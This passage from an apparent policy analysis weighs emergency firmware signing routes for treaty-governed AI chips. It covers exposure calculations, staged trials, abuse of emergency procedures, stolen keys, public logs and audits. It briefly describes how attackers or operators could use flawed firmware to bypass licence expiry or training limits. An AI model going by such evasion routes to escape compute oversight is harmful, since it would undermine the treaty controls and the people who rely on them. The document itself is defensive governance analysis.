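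Petrie suggests storing several spare licences on a chip so that work isn't interrupted, but a single spare issued before the fix would triple the average delay, from 3.5 days to 10.5 for weekly licences. The proposed off-switch avoids this by resetting the chip's allowance to zero at every start and requiring a fresh licence, but patched chips would then stay idle if the licensing service was down.

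The oversight body can prepare for a forced update before the fix is ready by issuing shorter licences. Suppose licences normally last 30 days, but the body issues only three-day ones once it declares an emergency. If the fix comes out eight days later, about 27% of chips will already have changed to short licences. This is only a partial remedy, so using short licences all the time is still better.

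Licensing also depends on the flawed firmware if that firmware enforces the licence, as in Petrie's design. An attacker who controls the firmware might make the chip ignore the expiry date or report a version it isn't running. The off-switch design instead puts the check in thousands of small circuits across the chip, which would be harder to bypass but would require new chips.

### Exposure under each signing route

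The following case is illustrative, and all its inputs are assumed. Attackers are exploiting a flaw in 100,000 chips, and a tested fix is ready. A full review takes 14 days, a week less than in the opening example. A fast track takes two days, and a vendor-only release needs no wait for other signatures. Total exposure is:

number of chips × (days to sign + average days to install)

| Signing route | Installation takes 10 days on average | Installation takes 1 day on average |
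|---|---|---|
| Full review, 14 days | 2.4 million chip-days | 1.5 million chip-days |
| Fast track, 2 days | 1.2 million chip-days | 300,000 chip-days |
| Vendor-only, no wait | 1.0 million chip-days | 100,000 chip-days |

The table leaves out the days before the fix was ready, which are the same for every route.

Replacing the full review with a fast track cuts exposure by 1.2 million chip-days, whether installation is fast or slow. Letting the vendor sign alone cuts it by another 200,000 chip-days, which is 67% of the exposure left under the fast track if installation is fast, but only 17% if it is slow.

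Installing the fix two days sooner on average could cut the same 200,000 chip-days of exposure. An operator that takes ten days can probably do this with larger batches or better preparation, while keeping the countersignature. An operator that takes one day cannot save two, so the case for vendor-only signing is strongest where operators are already very fast.

Operators can also prepare while the approvers are signing. If two of the ten days go on arranging spare capacity and waiting for jobs to finish, operators could do that during the fast track. Installation would then take eight days after the countersignature, for a total of ten, the same as with a vendor-only release. For this to work, the oversight body would have to tell operators, when it declared the emergency, which chips were affected, but it would not have to tell them what the flaw was.

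Meta's network card updates give a rough idea of which column is more realistic. If updates reach 90% of machines in four weeks at a steady pace, the average installation time is about 16 days. A vendor-only release would then remove 11% of the exposure left under a fast track. If reaching 90% takes ten weeks, as it did for one of Meta's releases without targeted upgrades, the average is 39 days and the share falls to 5%. A determined operator might update GPUs much faster in a real emergency, but no public measurements show this.

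Chip-days measure exposure fairly well when operators use a flaw to escape limits on training, because twice as many unpatched chips can do about twice as much unreported work. They are a weaker measure for model theft, where an attacker may need only one vulnerable server that holds the model. Operators should therefore patch the machines with their most valuable models first, even if this slows the rest of the rollout.

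### If publishing the fix attracts attackers

The calculation above treats a day before the release and a day after it as equally dangerous. But publishing a fix can attract new attackers, as it may have done with SharePoint.

If each exposed chip is five times as likely to be attacked on a given day after publication, each day of installation counts as five. The multiplier is assumed, and the other inputs are the same as before:

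| Signing route | Installation takes 10 days on average | Installation takes 1 day on average |
|---|---|---|
| Full review, 14 days | 6.4 million weighted chip-days | 1.9 million weighted chip-days |
| Fast track, 2 days | 5.2 million weighted chip-days | 700,000 weighted chip-days |
| Vendor-only, no wait | 5.0 million weighted chip-days | 500,000 weighted chip-days |

Vendor-only signing now removes only 4% of the exposure left under the fast track if installation is slow, and 29% if it is fast. Most of the danger comes after publication, so speeding up installation matters more than before.

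In this example, holding back a signed fix briefly can even make sense. Each extra day of waiting adds one day at the old level of danger, while each day cut from the average installation time removes the equivalent of five. A one-day wait is therefore worthwhile if it lets operators install the fix at least five hours sooner on average, for example because they have already drained their servers. This assumes the fix stays secret during the wait. If it leaks, attackers can use the extra day while operators still lack the fix.

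If no attacker knows about the flaw before publication, total exposure is the same under all three routes: 5.0 million weighted chip-days with slow installation and 500,000 with fast installation. A vendor-only release would then have no advantage, and the approvers could use the time for a fuller review.

### When the fix itself is faulty

A rushed fix may break the machines it was meant to protect. The best-documented recent example of a fast update channel failing this way involved CrowdStrike, whose Falcon security software runs on customers' computers.

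CrowdStrike had two ways to update Falcon on Windows. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of the program went through extensive testing and a staged release, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. A quicker channel delivered small configuration files that described new attack techniques. These went through an automatic validator, but CrowdStrike didn't release them in stages or let customers delay them.

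On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file through the quick channel at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. Withdrawing the file didn't repair computers that had already crashed, and about 99% of the Windows installations were back online by July 29.

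CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a small mistake. A definition had 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 inputs. Earlier files and tests accepted any value in the last field, so the program never had to read it. One of the new entries required a particular value there, so the program tried to read a 21st input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. The validator had approved the file because it also expected 21 inputs.

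CrowdStrike added a check for missing inputs on July 25 and planned to have it available for all affected versions by August 9, three weeks after the failure. It also introduced staged releases for the quick channel and let customers choose when to install that channel's files.

The file was a routine update that crashed host computers, not an emergency security patch for AI chips. But an oversight body might well put such a change in a pre-approved class with a short review, because it contained only configuration data and several similar files had worked without trouble. The validator's mistake is a good reason to test even those changes on real chips, with the firmware that will use them.

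A brief trial on a few production servers, often called a canary, would probably have revealed the fault. To estimate the value of such a trial for AI chips, suppose a faulty fix would put a chip out of action for six days: three to correct the fix, two for the fast track and one to install it. Suppose also that the operator considers a day of exposure half as bad as a day out of action. A two-hour trial leaves each waiting chip exposed for two more hours, which is as bad as one hour out of action. If the fix turns out to be faulty, the trial spares each waiting chip the equivalent of 72 hours out of action, because the chip keeps working while exposed for those six days.

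The trial is therefore worthwhile if it would catch a fault in more than one fix in 72, or 1.4%. A full day's trial would have to catch faults in more than about 17% of fixes to be worthwhile. Two hours seems a sensible default for an emergency fix. The oversight body could run the trial before publication, on servers in several approvers' countries, so that no state gets a working fix early.

A short trial won't catch faults that take months to appear. NVIDIA's March 2026 firmware for the B200 fixed a fault that made GPUs hang after more than 60 days without a restart. No emergency trial could last that long, though chips running a 14-day vendor-only release would restart well before such a fault appeared.

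The corrected firmware needs new signatures, so the reviewers should stay on call until the trial has finished. The second review should be quicker because they already know the code. Servers in the trial could also wait until the two hours are over before advancing the anti-rollback counter, which would let them return to the old firmware if the fix fails.

The licensing rules also need an exception for faulty fixes. If every new licence requires a release that crashes the chips, operators must choose between a broken machine and an unlicensed one. The oversight body should wait for the trial to succeed before it makes the fix compulsory. It could also license chips that run a countersigned reserve release instead.

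Recovery is harder still if the update process depends on the part that has broken. Gupta and colleagues describe a fault that stopped some of Meta's servers from starting over the network, which was the first step of the standard firmware update. The failures also triggered repair tickets, which made the maintenance system skip the trays holding those servers. Meta also had no established process for building and signing an emergency release. Together with other gaps in its tools, these problems turned a one-week fix into a six-week recovery, even though Meta needed no outside approval.

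## Keeping the emergency route from becoming the ordinary one

A vendor-only release skips the approvers, so it will always be the quickest way to ship firmware, urgent or not. Unless using the route has some drawback for the vendor, the treaty could still formally require a countersignature while most chips run code that the approvers haven't accepted. This could happen in five main ways, each of which leaves signs that an auditor could find.

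| How the route becomes a bypass | What an auditor would see | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of an emergency widens | More declarations, on weaker evidence | Outsiders judge old and new declarations against the same written test |
| Unrelated changes ride along with a fix | Changed code that the flaw report doesn't explain | The approvers ratify only a version without the extra changes |
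| Vendor-only releases follow one another in a chain | Many days since the chips last ran countersigned code | A quota, or extra signatures for each further release |
| A government orders the vendor to use the route | Little evidence of a flaw, or a release installed in only one country | Chips refuse releases missing from a public log |
| Somebody steals the emergency key | A signed release that the vendor doesn't recognise | The key expires every year, and renewing it takes a countersignature |

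### When emergencies stop being exceptional

The US Supreme Court's emergency docket shows how quickly an exceptional procedure can become a regular one. A party that loses in a lower court normally appeals, which can take months or years. In an emergency, it can ask the Supreme Court to suspend the lower court's order in the meantime. The justices often answer within weeks, sometimes without giving reasons. The legal scholar Stephen Vladeck has counted the federal government's requests:

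| Period | Requests | Requests per year |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush and Obama, 2001–2017 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Trump's first term, 2017–2021 | 41 | 10 |
| Biden, 2021–2025 | 19 | 5 |
| First 20 weeks of Trump's second term | 19 | 49, if that pace had lasted a year |

Lower courts blocked many more federal policies in the later periods, often nationwide, so the government had more orders to contest. These counts therefore don't prove that it abused the procedure. But the government also had a good reason to keep filing requests, because the Court had granted at least part of 28 of the 41 from Trump's first term.

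An oversight body that saw its emergency declarations double would have the same difficulty. Attackers might have become more active, or the duty officers might have become less strict. To find out which, the body could give outside examiners a mix of old and recent declarations once a year, with the dates removed, and ask whether each one meets the written test. If the recent ones fail more often, the definition has widened.

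The test also has to rule out emergencies unrelated to a flaw in the chips, like the theft that led Arbitrum's council to freeze the stolen funds. A popular misuse of the emergency route is probably more dangerous to a treaty than an unpopular one, because fewer people object when somebody cites it as a precedent.

### Changes that ride along with a fix

Anyone with a change that might not pass an ordinary review would be tempted to add it to an urgent security fix, much as US lawmakers want to attach the chip-security bills to the annual defence bill. Even well-meaning engineers who have waited three weeks for each routine countersignature will want to include their finished work in whatever ships next.

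The examiners already have to list what a fix changes, so they can find extra changes by matching each altered part of the code to the flaw report. If a flaw needs 40 changed lines and the release changes 2,000, the vendor has to explain the other 1,960.

The examiners should tell the vendor which changes to remove, and the approvers should ratify the smaller version. Refusing the whole release would punish the operators, who still need the fix. Having to build and test the release twice is a modest penalty for the vendor, but it is probably enough to stop engineers from including such changes for convenience.

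Aarne and Petrie consider building limits on future updates into the hardware. They find a ratchet most feasible, which would allow the rules only to become more permissive. It would protect users from a release that throttles their chips, but it would let a vendor-only release remove a limit on training. A ratchet that allowed only stricter rules would prevent that removal but permit throttling. A vendor-only release should leave the treaty's limits unchanged, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone can write precise technical rules for broad aims such as never disadvantaging a particular state. The examiners would have to judge for themselves whether a release changes the limits.

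### A chain of temporary releases

Each vendor-only release expires, but the vendor can follow it with another. The share of the year that a chip spends on unapproved code is:

number of vendor-only releases × days each one lasts ÷ 365

With two 30-day emergency releases in a year, the chip spends 60 of 365 days, or 16% of the year, on code that only the vendor has approved. Six in a row raise that to 49%, even though every release keeps to its time limit. The table shows how different rules change these figures. All the inputs are assumed, including that the approvers ratify none of the releases and that the chip installs each one on the day it is signed.

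| Rule | Vendor wants 2 releases | Vendor wants 6 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day lifetime | 16% | 49% |
| 14-day lifetime | 8% | 23% |
| 3-day lifetime | 2% | 5% |
| 30-day lifetime, at most 2 a year | 16% | 16%, and four fixes wait for the countersignature |
| 30-day lifetime, with one foreign approver's signature from the third release on | 16% | 16% on the vendor's signature alone, 33% with one approver's as well |

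**A shorter lifetime** reduces the figure most, but it works badly for operators who install slowly. If an operator updates its fleet at a steady pace over 20 days, 70% of its chips will have a 14-day release by the time that release expires, but only 15% will have a 3-day release before it expires. If a dispute prevents ratification for 30 days, the vendor would need ten 3-day releases to cover it. If each installation takes a server out of service for four hours, every server would lose 40 hours, compared with four for a single 30-day release.

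**A quota** doesn't block any fixes until the vendor has used it up. Emergencies are rarely independent, because one flaw prompts people to look for similar ones, and attackers can get around a hasty fix, as they did with SharePoint. Suppose genuine emergencies that need a vendor-only release occur once every two years on average. If they were independent, a quota of two a year would block a fix in about 1.4% of years, or one year in 70. If they came in groups of three, with one group every six years, the same quota would block a fix in about one year in six.

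A dispute that stops the approvers from ratifying the first two emergency fixes would probably also stop them from countersigning a third, which would exceed the quota. If the dispute delays that fix by 30 days on 100,000 chips, the quota adds 3 million chip-days of exposure, more than the slowest route in the earlier comparison.

Two changes would make a quota less harmful. The approvers could stop counting a release once they have ratified it, so a vendor whose fixes are sound would never run out of releases. The vendor could also carry unused releases over to the next year, to a maximum of four. Four releases that each last 14 days would leave chips on unapproved code for 56 days, compared with 60 days for two 30-day releases.

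**A rising threshold** avoids a fixed limit on emergency releases. The vendor could sign the first two alone, but the third would also need a signature from one approver outside the vendor's home country. If there are four such approvers, and each independently has a 90% chance of signing within 12 hours, there is a 99.99% chance that at least one will sign in that time. An outage that cut off all four would still block the third fix, but in a political dispute the vendor would need to persuade only one foreign government that the fix was sound.

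The best combination seems to be to have emergency releases expire after 14 days, leave ratified releases out of the count, and require one foreign government's signature from the third unratified release on. With six unratified releases in a year, chips would then spend 8% of the year running releases signed only by the vendor, and another 15% running releases that one foreign government had also signed.

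An approver that never answers can force a vendor to issue a chain of temporary releases and then complain about them. The record of each release should therefore show whether the approvers refused it, asked for changes or let the deadline pass.

### When a government puts pressure on the vendor

A vendor has to obey the law where it operates, so its government might order it to sign something. China has already accused NVIDIA of having hidden control over its chips. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking on advanced chips and said American experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

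NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should never have a kill switch, because hackers could exploit it. The regulator published no technical evidence for its suspicion, and outsiders can't easily check NVIDIA's denial because most of the firmware is closed.

NVIDIA's answer was about what its chips contained at the time. The company could use its signing key to change that in the next update, and inspecting today's firmware can't show what a later update might add. Before accepting a vendor-only route, China would probably want strong proof that the US government couldn't use it in secret.

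A more recent decision shows how a vendor's policy can follow its government's. In 2025 NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool for customers. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing, to use the tool so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for US export audits. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA also created a national security team that will work with the intelligence community.

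A voluntary tool for locating chips became compulsory for some of NVIDIA's foreign customers within about a year, while Congress was considering stricter rules. The requirement isn't a backdoor, since NVIDIA announced it openly and it concerns where chips are, not what firmware they run. An emergency signing route could similarly become routine without anyone breaking a promise.

The most useful protection is to make it impossible for the vendor to comply secretly with a government order. If chips require a log receipt before installing a patch, a secrecy order can't hide a vendor-only release from the other approvers. The vendor could also place its five emergency keyholders in different countries, with at most two under any one government, since a release needs three of them. This protection is limited because a government can order the vendor to replace its keyholders, so the approvers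 should hear of every replacement before the new keyholder can sign.

Publicity deters a government only if it has something to lose when others find out. Aarne and Petrie model this as a game between two rival powers. They give continued cooperation a value of 1 to each side. A state gains by cheating if this product is greater than 1:

value of winning an AI race × chance that the race avoids catastrophe × chance that the first cheater wins

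They suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 and that the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%. Cheating then makes sense only if the first cheater wins more than 74% of the time, because 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9) = 0.74. They expect rapid detection to keep that chance close to 50%, so a public log and a quick audit should be enough to deter cheating.

The result depends heavily on the value of winning. If a government values winning at 2.5, it gains from cheating whenever its chance of winning is above 44%, and even immediate detection wouldn't deter it. The approvers would then need to limit what a vendor-only release could achieve before they responded, for example by giving the release a shorter lifetime.

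### Stolen signing keys

In early 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole a large number of files from NVIDIA. The group gave the company until March 4 to make its GPU drivers open source and leaked some of the files, including two code-signing certificates. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reports that the security specialist Bill Demirkapi drew attention to the certificates and that another researcher found malware signed with them a few hours later.

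According to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022), the malware included a password-stealing tool and programs for controlling a computer remotely. The certificates could be used to sign Windows software but not GPU firmware, so the theft doesn't show that NVIDIA's chips would have accepted an attacker's code.

Both certificates had already expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018. Windows normally rejects software signed with an expired certificate unless a timestamp shows that it was signed before the certificate expired. But ITPro explains that Windows made an exception for certificates issued before July 29, 2015, so it accepted drivers signed with these two anyway. A chip with a similar exception for old keys would have the same weakness, and if the exception were in its permanent boot code, nobody could remove it.

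Attackers kept using the certificates after the first reports. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* describes a malicious driver that closely resembled an earlier one signed with a stolen NVIDIA certificate. Sophos concluded that the attackers were seeking increasingly trusted signatures. MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls*, part of a public catalogue of attack methods, also lists several hacking groups that have signed malware with stolen or otherwise valid certificates.

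An emergency key should stop working on a fixed date, such as one year after the approvers last renewed it. If a thief copied it at a random point in the year, the copy would work for another six months on average. The approvers could disable the key sooner through a countersigned release, but only on the chips that installed that release.

A recent ransomware claim shows how little an oversight body might know when it has to decide whether somebody has stolen a key. On November 18, 2026, a group called The Gentlemen listed NVIDIA as a victim and threatened to publish its data ten days later. *Hackers Give NVIDIA Until November 28 As Ransomware Gang Threatens Data Leak* (Velasco, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who had found "no indication" that NVIDIA's own systems were affected. NVIDIA was investigating an incident at a service provider.

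*Hacking Group Says It Breached Nvidia* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the group posted no sample files and did not say what it had taken. A researcher quoted in the article warned that the group had exaggerated earlier claims and reused stolen data.

A second group, INC Ransom, claimed on December 3 to have about 650 gigabytes of NVIDIA files. It posted 25 images and set a 21-day deadline. Naprys (2026), in *NVIDIA Hit with a massive 650GB data theft claim by INC Ransom*, reported that NVIDIA had not confirmed the claim. A day later, EconoTimes' *INC Ransom Claims 650 GB of Files Came From Nvidia* (2026) noted that the files could have come from a partner and that nobody had independently verified them.

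Neither group has said that it holds signing keys, but InternetUA's *Хакери заявили про крадіжку 650 ГБ даних NVIDIA* (2026) lists firmware and debugging material for management controllers and other server parts among the data INC Ransom claims to have stolen. A thief couldn't use that material to sign a release, but could study it for flaws. If the claim is true, the theft could lead to more emergencies even though NVIDIA's keys are safe.

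If an unproven claim appears on an extortion site, the oversight body should keep the emergency route open but require one approver's signature on any vendor-only release until the vendor has checked its key records. A thief with a copied key couldn't supply that signature, and a genuine fix would be delayed by only a few hours. If the body closed the route instead, an attacker could make a false claim just before exploiting a flaw, and these two groups would have closed the route twice in 15 days.

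### What a public log can reveal

A transparency log is a public list that anyone can add to but nobody can edit undetected. For firmware, each entry records a release's digest, when the release was signed and which key was used. The log's operator combines the digests in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one digest represents the whole list. Altering or deleting an old entry changes that top digest. A chip can confirm that a release is among 1,000 entries by checking only about ten digests.

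A dishonest operator could still show one list to the chips and another to the public. Independent witnesses prevent this by checking that each new list extends the previous one and then signing its top digest. The chip would accept a release only if witnesses from, say, two countries had signed. Each extra witness makes it harder to hide a release, but also adds another party that an outage could cut off.

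Websites already depend on logs of this kind. Browsers trust a site because a certificate company has vouched for it, and those companies record their certificates in public logs. In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, whose staff had issued it, first said they had made 23 such certificates as tests. Further searches found 164 more for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Without the logs, outsiders would have had no obvious way to check Symantec's first count.

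A firmware log would reveal similar things:

- how often the vendor uses its emergency key, and how long each release goes without ratification
- a release signed with a stolen key, because the vendor would see an entry that it didn't make
- a release meant for one country only, if chips elsewhere never report running it

The log can't show what a release does, because a digest gives no information about the code. It also can't show whether there was an emergency, or whether reviewers missed a back door in a release with every required signature. Releases can be left out of the log, so it gives little protection unless the chips require proof of entry. It is useful mostly when people compare it with other records, such as the chips' attestations and the vendor's own list of signatures.

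Logging carries a small security risk. Attackers can learn from an entry that the vendor has just signed an urgent fix, though not what it fixes. This hardly matters if the vendor publishes the fix within the hour.

### The audit after each use

Every vendor-only release should lead to an audit, including those that the approvers ratify without complaint. The people who declared the emergency, reviewed the fix or signed it shouldn't run the audit. It could work like this, with assumed time limits:

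1. In the first week, inspectors visit a random sample of chips and compare their attestations with the log.
2. The examiners hand over their list of changes and mark any that the flaw report doesn't explain.
3. The auditors compare the emergency key's usage records with the log, and interview the keyholders and duty officers.
4. Within 30 days of the approvers' decision, the auditors publish their findings. They can hold back details of the exploit for up to 90 days while operators finish patching.

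The sample in step 1 can be small. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one device in 1,000 would detect a batch of 1,000 compromised devices 63% of the time. The same arithmetic applies if somebody installs an unlogged release on 1,000 chips. Testing one chip in 200 would raise the chance of detection to 99% and would require 500 inspections for a fleet of 100,000. This assumes the inspectors choose the chips and nobody has hidden any from them.

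The auditors should also publish yearly totals, since a pattern may be visible only across several releases.

| Measure | What might be wrong | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of releases sent by the emergency route rises | The definition of an emergency has widened | Attackers found a new type of flaw |
| Time to ratification rises | Approvers are stalling, or the vendor is withholding information | The fixes have become more complicated |
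| Refusals rise, or there are none for years | The vendor is careless, or the approvers sign anything | Stricter examiners, or a careful vendor |
| More lines changed per flaw | Unrelated changes are riding along | One flaw affected many parts of the code |

A vendor can easily manipulate the share of its releases that are emergencies. If it makes 28 releases in a year and six are emergencies, the share is 21%, but splitting the 22 ordinary releases into 44 smaller ones lowers it to 12%. The auditors should therefore also publish the number of emergency releases, counting vendor-only and fast-track releases separately.

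Annual counts this small also vary a lot by chance. A vendor that needs one vendor-only release a year on average will need three or more in about 8% of years, so a single year with three is weak evidence of abuse. Nine in three years would be much stronger evidence, because the same vendor would need nine or more only about 0.4% of the time.

Time to ratification is most useful if the auditors split it into days waiting for the vendor and days waiting for the approvers. The auditors should also count requests for changes, because refusals alone can understate how closely the approvers review a fix, as with Britain's surveillance warrants. They could also test the examiners with planted back doors, as the oversight body might test AI reviewers, and publish the results.

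### Would strict safeguards discourage patching?

Quotas, audits and the possible loss of its emergency key may discourage a vendor from releasing an urgent fix. It could describe an exploited flaw as routine, hide the fix in its next ordinary release, or save its last vendor-only release for a worse flaw. Chips would then stay exposed because of rules meant to protect them. This objection is serious because the vendor usually knows about a flaw first and can delay without anyone noticing.

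Most of these safeguards, however, restrict the vendor's power to sign alone without limiting its ability to patch. It can send unlimited fixes through the fast track. A vendor that wanted to avoid the audit would normally have to wait only a day or two longer for the countersignature. It would also have commercial reasons to patch, and EU law would still require it to report an exploited flaw.

The penalties matter more than the amount of paperwork. If the approvers suspend the emergency key whenever a fix turns out to be faulty, a sensible vendor will hesitate to use it. They should suspend it only for dishonesty, such as an invented emergency or a concealed change. American aviation has a similar rule. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA's safety reporting system within ten days normally escapes a penalty, but deliberate violations and crimes are not protected. The regulator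 gives up some punishments to learn about mistakes it would otherwise miss.

The objection is strongest when the approvers are deadlocked and the vendor has used up its quota, because the vendor may then have a sound fix that no chip will accept. This risk is the main reason to prefer a rising threshold.

The auditors can check whether the safeguards are discouraging vendors by measuring the time from when a vendor learns of a flaw to when it submits a fix. They would need pre-treaty figures for comparison and access to the vendor's internal records, since a stalling vendor would be unlikely to report the right starting date. If that time grew by a day for each of ten security releases a year, 100,000 chips would gain a million chip-days of exposure annually. Blocking one fix for ten days would add the same exposure, so the approvers would have good reason to relax the rules.
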